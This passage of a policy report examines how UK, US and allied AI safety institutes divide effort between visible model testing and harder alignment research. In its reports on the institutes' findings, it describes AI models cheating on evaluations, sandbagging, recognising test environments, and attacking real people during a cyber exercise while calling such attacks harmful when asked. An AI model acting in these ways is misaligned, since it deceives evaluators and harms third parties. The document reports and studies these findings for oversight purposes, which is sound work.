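| Alignment, control, and whether tests can be trusted | 2 | 9 | 12 |
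| What models can do | 9 | 4 | 9 |
| Safeguards against misuse | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| Tools, statistics and engineering | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Effects on people and society | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Partnerships, meetings and general updates | 8 | 4 | 7 |
| Total | 23 | 33 | 41 |

The share in the first row, which covers the hard problems, rose from 9 percent in 2024 to 27 percent in 2025 and 29 percent in 2026. If ministers' preference for security had pushed staff away from alignment, that share should have fallen after the renaming.

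Another reader might classify several posts differently. For example, the first row includes structured arguments that a system is safe and two announcements that aren't research papers. But the row's share would still have doubled if a stricter reader removed a third of its posts from 2025 and 2026 and left the 2024 figure unchanged.

A count of posts can't show how staff spend their time, because a post might report two days of work or two years, and confidential tests for ministers or companies may never appear. Since the list includes only published work, it can show whether the institute avoids difficult subjects but not whether it avoids slow ones.

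Rost (2026) writes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that the institute's 2025 change of remit excluded bias, discrimination and broader social harms. The institute did drop bias, but none of the 23 listed posts from 2024 had been mainly about it. It has continued to work on social harms. Since the renaming, it has published work on whether chatbots misinform voters, whether they flatter their users, and how much they raise productivity at work.

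### The work that ministers can use

Testing gets quick results for a government. In April 2026 the institute published its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was unusually good at hacking. By mid-April the government had cited the institute's analysis in a warning to British companies, reproduced in Wired-Gov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026). Two weeks later the technology secretary told reporters that other countries were "extremely interested" in learning from the institute, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

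DSIT's last annual accounts suggest what senior officials valued. In a statement there, the permanent secretary, the ministry's top civil servant, praised the institute for the number of models it had tested, its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its access agreements with developers, its growth and its testing software. The statement doesn't mention alignment research. But the ministry's main indicators included no target for any of this. The only indicator under "technology you can trust" was the share of adults who had come across harmful content online. The institute's reward for visible work therefore seems to be praise and attention more than a formal score.

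The table below applies the two-question test to its main activities.

| Activity | Result within a budget cycle? | Accepted method? | Known size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of new models | Yes | For showing an ability, but not for ruling one out | More than 30 models by March 2026 |
| *Frontier AI Trends Report* | Yes | Yes, as a summary of tests | Two years of testing |
| Persuasion study | Yes | Yes | Almost 77,000 participants |
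| International AI Safety Report | Yes | Yes, as a review of evidence | Interim report in 2024, full report in 2025 |
| Work on crime and social resilience | Mostly | Varies | Includes 20 grants of up to £200,000 |
| Research on alignment, control and the limits of tests | Papers, but no final answers | No | Most of 23 posts |
| Alignment Project | An announcement, but few findings | No | 60 projects, £27m |

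The *Trends Report*, published in December 2025, is the institute's most quotable product. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the AI minister said it put "evidence, not speculation" at the centre of policy. The report found that models could complete hacking tasks that would normally need someone with ten years' experience. It also found that safeguards were improving. According to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards 'improving' as systems advance*, every system remained vulnerable, but the institute's experts now needed hours instead of minutes to find a general way round a model's safety rules.

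That improvement is real, but the figure measures only how long one team took with the methods it had. It was not a reliable estimate of the time an attacker would need. Two months later, the institute announced an automated technique that finds such bypasses even in the best-defended systems.

The persuasion study, published in *Science* in December 2025, shows that visible work with an accepted method can still be very good research. Researchers randomly assigned people in Britain to political conversations with different chatbots and measured how their opinions changed. How developers trained and instructed a chatbot affected its persuasiveness more than whether it tailored its arguments to the individual. The techniques that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. An institute that ran only studies like this one would be neglecting alignment, but its research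 would still be worthwhile.

Work on crime is closer to ministers' everyday concerns. The institute has developed a way to measure how much AI helps with three kinds of fraud and cybercrime, and works with other parts of government on preventing AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Its resilience grants, of up to £200,000 each, went to 20 outside projects on risks from AI in wider society, so they cost at most £4 million in total.

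The International AI Safety Report was a different kind of task because the institute coordinated other people's expertise. Governments commissioned the report at Bletchley Park, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired it. The institute published an interim version in May 2024, and Kyle (2025) sent the full report to the Commons science committee the following January. Summarising published research doesn't solve any hard problem, but this visible product gave a minister a reason to support slower research. Kyle cited the report when he later told Parliament that models themselves might be dangerous.

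### Research that makes its own tests look worse

The institute has repeatedly pointed out weaknesses in tests that ministers have quoted, whereas Leaver's theory of timid officials implies that an evaluator will keep quiet about them.

In July 2026 the institute reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which weakens some of its most quoted results. Another post that summer showed that capping a model's computing power changes both its measured ability and how fast AI appears to be advancing. The institute had been reporting that the length of hacking tasks models can finish was doubling every few months, and its research now suggested that such a rate depends partly on how much computing power evaluators allow.

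A study of sandbagging had equally discouraging results. One group of researchers trained some models to hide their abilities, and a second group tried ten methods but couldn't reliably identify those models. Further training tended to bring out the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging too, so a jump in performance didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything.

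The institute has also studied the clues that might reveal to a model that it is being tested. In April 2026 staff put an AI agent in a sealed test environment and let it look around. Despite their precautions, the agent named the institute, identified one of the operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. This makes it hard to argue that removing the obvious signs of a test is enough to stop a model recognising it, though it doesn't show that models in ordinary tests do the same, or that they change their behaviour when they do.

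Although none of this research solves the problem it addresses, it rules out a simple version of the displacement claim, in which staff with plenty of routine tests to run never ask whether the tests work.

### When a test went wrong

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute ran 122 attempts at hacking exercises, using seven models. Investigators found 19 unauthorised actions in ten of those attempts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The models were supposed to attack only a simulated network, but some of their actions affected real people and organisations.

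Unauthorised behaviour occurred in 8 percent of attempts under unusual test conditions, a rate that would be alarming in ordinary use. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* explains that staff had deliberately given the models open internet access and disabled some safety filters to find out what the models could do. These settings also made it possible for a model to cause trouble outside the exercise.

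In October the institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, a study of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 went furthest. Researchers replayed the scenario with some details changed. In one version they told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the exercise, and it attacked just as often. Yet when they asked it separately about such an attack, it often answered that the attack would be harmful.

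An evaluator who had only interviewed the model would therefore have got its behaviour wrong. The result is also evidence against the comforting explanation that the model attacked because it thought the target was part of the game. It doesn't rule this out, because the model may not have believed the researchers.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays but also remarked more often that they were being tested. They may have become safer, better at recognising tests, or both. The researchers had run into the second hard problem while working on the third, and a lower attack rate couldn't resolve either problem.

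The institute had its own reasons to investigate. It was responsible for the test, and a short apology wouldn't have restored its reputation with companies or Parliament. Still, the accident changed what it worked on. Of its nine posts after the July exercise, four concerned the incident, similar behaviour in an OpenAI model, or the security of the institute's test systems. In the multitask model's terms, routine testing and research on a hard problem helped each other here, because the test led staff to a question they might not otherwise have asked.

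### Permission to test

Critics of the institute mostly object to its legal position. Rost rates six arrangements for governing AI on six standards from political theory, and finds that the institute fails on one, the power to correct or stop a dangerous system. No law created the institute, companies can withdraw their cooperation at any time, and it can't require changes to a model or block a release. Rost made the ratings alone and offers the overall patterns as hypotheses, but the facts about the institute's powers aren't in dispute.

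The weakness became obvious in September 2026, when the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute (AJ Bell, *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*). The White House had asked American companies to hold back new models until US agencies had reviewed them, and the institute did not regain access for 17 days (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). Neither the British government nor the institute had any legal means of objecting.

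In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of statutory access among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. The MPs praised the institute's research but pointed out that voluntary cooperation doesn't ensure that companies disclose incidents, or that anything happens when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The campaign group ControlAI wants the institute to become a regulator, and argues that the government has already promised to put it on a statutory footing.

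Parliament has also had some trouble supervising the institute. In a September letter, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, the committee's chair complained that the institute had taken almost two months to answer a request to meet (Byrne, 2026). The institute's representatives did give evidence the following month, on the same day as four AI companies.

Most of these criticisms have reasonable answers. Ministers could set up the institute within months because they didn't need a law, and companies may be more open with an adviser than with an inspector who can fine them. Ministers' freedom to change the institute's remit also let them add work on hard problems, through the Alignment Project, as easily as they removed work on bias. Rost acknowledges that a legal right to test a model wouldn't be enough for evaluators to tell whether it was hiding something.

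Voluntary access could still distort the institute's choice of work. A company offers a new model for a short period before release, and if the institute doesn't test it then, it loses the chance. Research on whether tests predict behaviour can be postponed. When access is also uncertain, a sensible director will move people to the new model. This would happen even if ministers never counted the tests, though only internal records of staff time could show how often it does.

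### The letter of 29 November

In a letter of 29 November, the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, warned the prime minister that today's safety techniques may not work on stronger systems. Andy Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs the next day (transcript in Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The directors wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models, which seemed to be speeding up development. They stressed their uncertainty but believed that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it.

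The directors' letter told the prime minister that nobody knows how to solve the problem they work on, which few public bodies would put in writing. This doesn't fit the theory that officials avoid awkward subjects, but it is an imperfect test of the theory because the letter supported what Burnham already wanted. He was about to take over the presidency of the G20 and was seeking an international agreement on AI, and his office published the letter the same afternoon. The directors might have been more hesitant if he had wanted reassurance.

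The letter may matter more for its effect on the institute's incentives. Burnham answered it with four principles, including human control at every level and independent checks on developers. If he keeps asking about control, he will in effect be rewarding research on it, and staff won't have to choose between working on the hard problem and getting the prime minister's attention. The risk is that a government wanting progress in time for a summit will settle for a declaration.

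### Do the alignment grants refute the claim?

The Alignment Project is the institute's largest known commitment to a hard problem. It began in July 2025 with £15 million for outside researchers. In February 2026 the institute announced the first 60 projects under the programme and total funding of £27 million. OpenAI pledged £5.6 million of that and Microsoft also contributed, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Other backers include Anthropic, Amazon's cloud computing business, the Canadian AI Safety Institute and the charity Schmidt Sciences.

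If the first 60 projects received all £27 million, they would average £450,000 each. The total is weaker evidence against displacement than it looks, because research grants usually last several years and part of the money isn't the institute's. It equals about 40 percent of the institute's annual budget, but spread over three years it is £9 million a year, or 14 percent. OpenAI alone provided a fifth of the total and almost half of the increase since the launch.

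The grants show that the institute does not ignore alignment, but they are small enough that more visible work could still have displaced a good deal of alignment work. In the multitask model, staff who care about hard problems can still do a good deal of work on them, but less than they would if visible work were rewarded less. Nobody can observe how much they would have done in that case.

Grants are also an odd test of the claim, because they mostly use other people's time. A university mathematician with a grant doesn't have to stop their research when a new model needs testing, so the programme fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to put hard-to-measure work in a separate job. It may have been a sensible way to protect alignment research from the testing schedule. If so, it suggests that the institute's leaders knew about the pressure.

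The companies' money raises a different worry, that the institute might go easy on its funders, several of which make models it tests. There is some evidence against this so far. Seven months after OpenAI's pledge, the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. One critical post doesn't rule out subtler influence, for instance on which research questions get funded.

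Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that the institute shouldn't become a research funder, because that would spread its technical staff, its most important asset, too thinly. They would rather it helped to build a British industry in AI assurance, the business of checking AI systems for customers, which the government thinks could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. They accept that this would need a "conscious political decision to widen its mandate". The change may be good for the economy, but it would move the institute away from funding research that may take a decade to produce results and towards work that ministers can measure in jobs and contracts.

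The lack of long-term AI incident records in the institute's portfolio fits the displacement claim better than alignment does. Keeping such records requires no new science, yet Rost found that Britain still has no effective system for reporting incidents. The institute has published a large study of the tools that AI agents use and disclosed its own accident, but neither is a continuing record of what goes wrong elsewhere. It has put far more visible effort into the difficult theory of alignment than into the easier work of recording incidents.

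That is what one would expect if the staff choose interesting problems and the ministers choose problems with countable results, because record-keeping appeals to neither group. The innocent explanation is that the institute can't make companies report anything. Ministers said in October that they would look at near-miss reporting in new cyber security legislation, but they haven't decided who would have to report or who would keep the records.

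## How governments redirected the US centre and the network of institutes

British ministers let their institute keep its alignment research when they renamed it. US officials have given theirs much less freedom. Since early 2025 they have renamed it twice, rewritten its task list, gone through two directors in four months and restricted what it may publish.

### A new task list

The Commerce Department gave the US AI Safety Institute a broad mandate when it announced the institute in November 2023. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) quotes the department's plan, which included standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, and places for researchers to study new risks. In February 2024 the department added a consortium of more than 280 companies, universities and other groups to help write guidelines. The institute also drafted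 guidance on preventing misuse of powerful models, and SIIA, a trade association with nearly 400 members, responded to the draft in *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024).

President Trump revoked his predecessor's AI order on the first day of his second term, and the US institute did not take part in the Paris AI summit that February. In late May, officials still planned to keep "safety" in its name. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that a draft press release gave it largely the same responsibilities.

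The US centre's name no longer included "safety" when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. NIST (2025) attributes the change to Lutnick, acting under Trump's direction. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) quotes Lutnick's complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Yet shortly before the announcement he had explained the need for the office by asking, "Has someone checked out this model? Is this a safe model?", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. He seems to have objected more to the word "safety" than to testing models.

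The six tasks on the centre's NIST page still include testing whether AI models can help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, but no longer cover authenticating AI-generated content. The new subjects are international competition in AI, foreign influence through foreign models, and opposition to other governments' "burdensome" rules.

In May 2026 NIST dropped "safety" from the consortium's name too. According to The National (2026), NIST said reorienting the group would help carry out Trump's AI Action Plan. ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026) describes the new work, which includes promoting American AI technology and supporting the use of AI in science. The consortium still has task groups on testing and measurement.

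### From American models to Chinese ones

The centre's best-known published evaluations follow the change of mission closely.

| Published | Model | Country | Who could get hold of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | United States | Evaluators needed Anthropic's consent |
| December 2024 | OpenAI's o1 | United States | Evaluators needed OpenAI's consent |
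| September 2025 | DeepSeek models | China | Anyone could download them |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | Anyone could download it |
| After 16 June 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | China | Anyone could download it |
| July 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K3, with the UK institute | China | Anyone could download it |

The institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet's skills in biology, hacking and software development. It also tried to break the model's safeguards, and publicly known tricks got the model to give answers it should have refused to give. The institute tested o1 on the same three skills and found it better than rival models in some areas and worse in others.

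The US centre's later focus on China came partly from government orders. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the centre to "conduct research and, as appropriate, publish evaluations" of how closely Chinese models follow the Communist Party's line. Khanna (2026), a letter from the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, quotes the passage.

But the staff had reasons of their own to choose Chinese models. Evaluators can download these without asking anyone, and a harsh report about DeepSeek won't jeopardise their access to the next American model. A centre that depends on the consent of American companies would probably have found Chinese models attractive even without an instruction. The table therefore can't show whether the centre was following orders or responding to incentives. It also covers only published work, and the centre has kept testing American models in private.

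### Work on the tests themselves

Research on how to test models continued under the new mission. NIST's draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, opens by stating that consistent practices for valid evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

A companion report on statistics separates two numbers that evaluators easily confuse. *Benchmark accuracy* is a model's success rate on a fixed set of questions, while *generalised accuracy* is its expected success rate on the wider population of similar questions (Executive Gov summarises the distinction). Suppose evaluators ask *n* questions *k* times each. Let *p* be the model's chance of getting a particular question right, and let *σ*² be the variance of *p* from one question to another. The squared standard errors of the two estimates are

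$$\text{benchmark: } \frac{\overline{p(1-p)}}{nk} \qquad\qquad \text{generalised: } \frac{\sigma^2}{n} + \frac{\overline{p(1-p)}}{nk}.$$

If a model always gets the same 50 questions right and the other 50 wrong on a 100-question test, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 50 percent, with no uncertainty. But *σ*² is 0.25, so the standard error for similar questions is 5 percentage points, and the model's true rate on them could easily be anywhere from 40 to 60 percent. Writing new questions would narrow that range, but asking the same 100 another thousand times wouldn't.

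This is progress on a small part of a hard problem. Evaluators can now say how far a score applies to questions like those on the test, but not how far it applies to real users' requests, which may look nothing like them.

NIST lists an agreement under which the centre supports the evaluation of AI that federal agencies are considering buying. The government will then use models that the centre has tested. If agencies recorded the mistakes those models made in daily work, the centre could compare those records with its test scores without having to ask an AI company for the data.

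### Two directors and an informal superior

In April 2026 the administration removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days as the centre's director. According to Khanna's letter, many people blamed his removal on hostility towards Anthropic. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that the government had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". The National Security Agency (NSA) was nevertheless reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

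Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Bennet (2026) reports in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that an official said everyone had understood the appointment to be temporary, while Khanna cites reports that the White House forced Fall out. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily. The Commerce Department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but it still hadn't in November.

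By then, according to two former officials who spoke to the Associated Press, an office of the White House had asked the centre to report to it informally (ABC News). Critics worry that the White House could soften findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Staff may now answer to the White House in practice, although the centre's formal mandate still places it inside NIST.

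### How far the publishing halt went

The halt in publishing followed an executive order of 2 June 2026. The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency the job of building a classified test of AI models' hacking ability, according to Budd (2026), a Republican senator's letter to two White House officials. The NSA's director decides when AI developers may see the results. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while they put the order into effect. Some people in the administration thought the order gave a new group the work that the centre was already doing, according to Gizmodo's summary of the Journal's report.

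The Associated Press overstated the case when it wrote in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 assessments both came out after the reported halt, and in November NIST asked for comments on a new draft about evaluation methods. The administration hasn't published its instruction, so outsiders can't tell exactly what it covers. It may apply mainly to American models, and it may also have blocked reports that the public never knew about.

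Khanna complains that the latest assessments of Chinese models no longer include results on propaganda and censorship, which the Action Plan had told the centre to study. If the halt caused this, one part of the administration stopped work that another part had ordered. Budd and Khanna, who belong to opposing parties, both objected to the limits on publishing, with no obvious effect. The theory of principal control is hard to apply here, because Congress pays for the centre but the White House decided what it could release.

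### What early access rewards

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) links to a May report that Google, Microsoft and xAI would give the government early access. The June order then called for a voluntary framework under which companies could provide their models up to 30 days before wider release, down from the 90 suggested in an earlier draft.

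The centre's role under that framework is hard to establish. The White House finished the framework in August without publishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In September the administration reached an agreement with a non-profit group that had sued for the documents. The administration then declined to produce key documents, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

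Secrecy doesn't necessarily remove the incentive to do countable work, because a funder can count classified reports as easily as public ones. But it prevents criticism from outside researchers, who might have noticed that a test was badly designed or that a model later behaved differently. The centre's tasks also include leading *unclassified* evaluations. If other agencies do the classified testing and the centre can't publish the rest, it has lost much of its audience.

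A 30-day limit favours tests that produce an answer in that time. It is also likely to favour clear answers, because the stakes are now so high. In June the administration forced Anthropic to disable a new model over security concerns, which Sy and Hudgins reported as unprecedented. Officials making such a decision want to know whether a model is dangerous, and they may not go back to an evaluator who says the test can't settle the question.

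That last step is an inference, and the opposite could happen. When a wrong test result can take a product off the market, both the government and the company have a strong reason to pay for better tests. The 2024 agreements also covered access after release, which would let staff check their predictions. No public evidence shows whether they do.

### Ten million dollars a year

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the centre in fiscal 2026. The institute had the same amount for 2024 to 2025, according to CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, before the Action Plan gave it new assignments.

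The House bill of June 2026 would double that to $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The bill would only authorise the spending, and Congress would have to appropriate the money separately. Twenty million is less than a quarter of the $84 million that the Institute for Progress thinks the centre needs for its readiness assignments alone. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the amount "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure (Roll Call). He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire.

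The committee unanimously approved the bill, which would rename the office again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. More usefully, the bill would write the office into law, so a future commerce secretary couldn't abolish it or replace its legal duties simply by announcing new ones.

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports AI research at NIST and two other science agencies as a way to "enhance American competitiveness". The committee recommended about $81 billion for all the agencies in its bill, roughly 8,000 times the centre's yearly allocation. Congress could afford a much larger centre if it wanted one, so money is unlikely to be the only obstacle. Members of Congress apparently agree more on whether the centre should exist than on how large it should be.

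### Orders can also protect dull work

The British institute keeps no ongoing record of AI incidents, but in the United States a government instruction started related work. *AI Incident Management*, a set of slides by NIST staff members Raunak and Cihon (2026), begins with the Action Plan's instruction that the government prepare to respond when AI systems fail.

They presented the slides at a May 2026 workshop with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which announces the resulting report, calls the work "motivated by federal directive" and lists sharing incident information as a future topic. In October, NIST and two security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents (gHale, *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, 2026).

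So far the order has produced a workshop, a report and a guidance document. These are easy to count, but none is a record of what has gone wrong. The House science committee has approved a bill that would require NIST to set up a voluntary programme for tracking AI flaws, which would come much closer to such a record.

Instructions explain the American centre's path better than staff incentives do. Staff who wanted attention and autonomy wouldn't have chosen to give up public reports on the most advanced models and answer informally to someone in the White House. Incentives matter more for what the instructions left open. For example, the centre's task list included improving measurement, but its scientists decided how to do it, and probably nobody in the White House asked for a paper on the variance of test questions.

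This makes the centre a poor test of the claim that public bodies drift towards visible work by themselves, because it had little chance to drift. Its case does show that a principal can push a body towards visible work, away from it, or both within a year.

### Small members of a renamed network

The United States also helped create an international network of institutes, which it launched in San Francisco in November 2024. The network grew out of an agreement in Seoul that May between the European Union and ten countries: Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Kenya was among the members at the launch.

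The network began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. NIST now calls it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, so "safety" has been dropped here too. The new name describes what the members have in common, although CFG found that each government interpreted its institute's purpose in its own way. The EU's AI Office isn't really an institute, because it enforces the AI Act.

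CFG's figures for the smaller members date from 2024, when several were still hiring.

| Member | Home | Reported money | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | National government | C$50m over five years | Few details announced by then |
| France | A computer science institute and a measurement laboratory | Unclear | New evaluations and regular testing campaigns |
| Japan | A government technology agency | Unclear | Designing evaluations, research on standards |
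| Singapore | The Digital Trust Centre | S$50m to set up the centre in 2022 | Testing, safer model design, tracing AI-generated content |

Canada's share is C$10 million a year. This is less than the American centre receives, but it is promised for five years, while the American funding depends on a yearly vote. Canada has also contributed to the British institute's alignment grants, which lets a small institute support work on hard problems without building a large laboratory.

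Other members write guidance. Japan AISI, for example, has published an introduction to AI incident response for company executives, security teams and policymakers. It explains why they should prepare and what to consider, but doesn't try to list best practices. This work is visible and has an accepted method. It is probably also a sensible use of a small team, since Japanese companies need advice in Japanese regardless of progress on alignment.

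### What joint tests can establish

The network's members have run several joint tests. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first, in 2024, on Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta had made available to download. They tested its academic knowledge, its performance in different languages, and whether it invented facts that weren't in a document it was given. Small differences in how the institutes set up the same test could change the scores.

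The next exercise covered ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Malay, and five types of harm. Testers translated more than 6,000 prompts and compared an AI model's judgments of the answers with those of human reviewers. Both the safeguards and the reliability of the AI judge varied between languages. In 2025 Singapore and Britain led a third exercise, on AI agents, which covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking. The organisers focused more on the problems of running such tests than on the models' scores.

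These are real findings about method, and a single institute would have struggled to make them. They mostly concern reliability, meaning whether different testers get the same result. The harder question is validity, or whether the result predicts behaviour in use. Psychologists who design exams have a formula that connects the two:

$$r_{xy} \le \sqrt{r_{xx}}.$$

Here *r*ₓₓ is the correlation between the scores that two institutes give to the same set of models, and *r*ₓᵧ is the correlation between one institute's scores and the models' behaviour in use. If the institutes' scores correlate at only 0.49, and their errors are unrelated, no score can correlate with behaviour in use at more than 0.7. Joint testing can raise that limit by showing institutes where their procedures differ, but it can't show that a test comes close to the limit, because two institutes could agree perfectly on a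 test that doesn't predict behaviour at all.

The members also have reasons to avoid the most informative exercises. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) sorts information by how safely the two largest institutes could give it to the network. Testing standards, software and definitions of incidents are safe to share. Detailed methods for drawing out dangerous abilities need more care, because a leak could help an attacker. Results from unreleased models should not go to the whole network, because companies might stop providing access. This leaves joint exercises that use public models and tests nobody minds revealing, and these exercises are also the easiest to announce.

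Thurnherr suggests that trusted pairs of countries could still share the sensitive material. Britain and the United States worked as such a pair in July 2026, when they examined Kimi K3 and reported that its safeguards had not stopped it from attempting to develop cyberattacks. The finding was specific and came within weeks, but it concerned one model's safeguards and did not address whether the test was sound.

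Thurnherr warns that too much cooperation could produce a research "monoculture", in which every institute adopts the same methods and nobody catches a shared mistake. Institutes may learn more about whether their tests are valid if they design separate tests of the same ability, predict how a model will behave after release, and then see whose prediction was closest. Members could do this with downloadable models without sharing secrets, but somebody would have to record how the models actually behaved.

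## Rules that could protect work on hard problems

Recording how AI models behave over years after release requires steady money and a funder willing to wait for results. Governments could provide both by passing laws, reserving money, or changing who decides what a body works on. Most experience with such rules comes from organisations that don't test AI models, including the IMF and the wider United Nations.

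### Why a new target can backfire

In the multitask model, staff divide limited effort according to what the funder rewards. Setting a target for an institute that neglects alignment, such as ten alignment papers a year, can therefore reduce real work on alignment. A funder who can't recognise progress on a hard problem has to count something else, and producing whatever the funder counts becomes a third task that competes for the staff's effort.

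Suppose that each pair of tasks competes for staff to the same degree *c*, and that papers written only to meet the target do nothing to solve the problem. As long as staff do some of all three tasks, the effort on task *i* is

$$t_i = \frac{a_i - cS}{1-c}, \qquad S = \frac{a_1+a_2+a_3}{1+2c},$$

where *a* is the reward for each task and *S* is total effort. The table keeps the earlier invented values, with *c* = 0.5 and rewards of 1 for visible work and 0.6 for hard problems.

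| Funder's decision | Visible work | Real work on hard problems | Papers written for the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.93 | 0.13 | None |
| Reward papers at a rate of 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Cut the reward for visible work from 1 to 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.27 | None |

The target more than doubles the work that the institute can label as alignment, but reduces real alignment work by more than half. Cutting the reward for visible work doubles real alignment work.

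A funder who could recognise real progress would do better to reward it directly. At these values, adding 0.1 to the reward for hard problems increases work on them twice as much as taking 0.1 off the reward for visible work. The case for that cut therefore depends on how badly the funder measures progress. Many alignment papers are also real research, so a target for alignment papers would do less harm than the table suggests.

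Ministers could reduce the reward for visible work without cutting the budget. They could stop quoting the number of models that the UK AI Security Institute has tested, and stop asking for a fixed number of reports. But visible work falls by more than a quarter in the example, and some of it is valuable, because a government needs to know quickly if a new model can break into a bank's computer systems.

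### Laws, endowments and separate units

A narrow legal mandate would make it harder for ministers to redirect a body and for its staff to take up new subjects. The House bill for the US centre would give it some of this protection. But a mandate protects only the work it lists, so naming the hard problem as a duty matters more than keeping the list short. Alignment isn't among the US centre's six tasks, and a law that confined the centre to them would exclude alignment more firmly than a minister's announcement does.

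Legal wording also restrains organisations less than one might expect. The IMF's legal mandate hasn't changed since 1978, yet the Fund now has strategies on climate, gender and digital money. Governments limited the ITU's AI work to telecommunications and the agency's core skills, but its staff still made AI clubs in schools part of that work.

Reserved money removes the pressure to show results before the next budget. Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, proposes an extreme version: an independent institute with about 14 resident scholars, $12 million a year and an endowment the donor can't take back. At a 4 percent annual payout, the endowment would have to start at $300 million, thirty times what Congress gives the US centre each year.

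Wallsten wants a new, endowed institution because each existing kind has failed researchers. Governments can repurpose their institutes, universities can close theirs, as Oxford did with its Future of Humanity Institute in 2024, and bodies that depend on industry money drift towards consensus. The proposed scholars would study companies, governments and their incentives, so they wouldn't need access to unreleased models. A laboratory studying whether models recognise tests would need that access, and companies could refuse it even if the laboratory had an endowment. An endowment would also make it harder to stop the scholars if they chose fruitless questions.

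Fixed multi-year grants, such as those of the UK institute's Alignment Project, are a weaker form of reserved money. They protect a researcher from changes in the annual budget, but the next minister can decline to renew them.

Putting testing and research in separate units reduces competition for staff and computers. It could also cut researchers off from test results that help them decide what to study. The UK institute's study of why Mythos 5 attacked real targets began with a testing accident, and researchers in a separate unit might never have read the transcripts. Separation also doesn't settle how much money each unit gets. A minister who prefers tests can still expand the testing unit, although a separate budget line would at least let outsiders see it happen.

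### The IMF examines its own growth

Ministers can't easily judge whether alignment research is going well, but other researchers often can. A panel of outside scientists could review an institute's agenda and reward progress rather than the number of papers. Independent reviewers would be hard to find, because many of the best qualified people work for AI companies or might apply for the institute's grants.

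The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office is a partial precedent. It reports that it is independent of the Fund's management, has access to internal documents and costs about half a percent of the Fund's budget. The same share of the UK institute's £66 million would be £330,000 a year, enough for a few reviewers.

In *The Evolving Application of the IMF's Mandate* (2024), the office examined how the Fund's work had grown between 2012 and 2023. The Fund regularly checks its members' economies, a task it calls surveillance. These checks traditionally covered exchange rates, monetary policy, public finances and the financial sector. Between 2018 and 2022 the Fund's Executive Board, which represents the member states, approved strategies for five newer subjects: governance, social spending, digital money, climate and gender. The office concluded that this expansion was legal and that members broadly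 wanted it.

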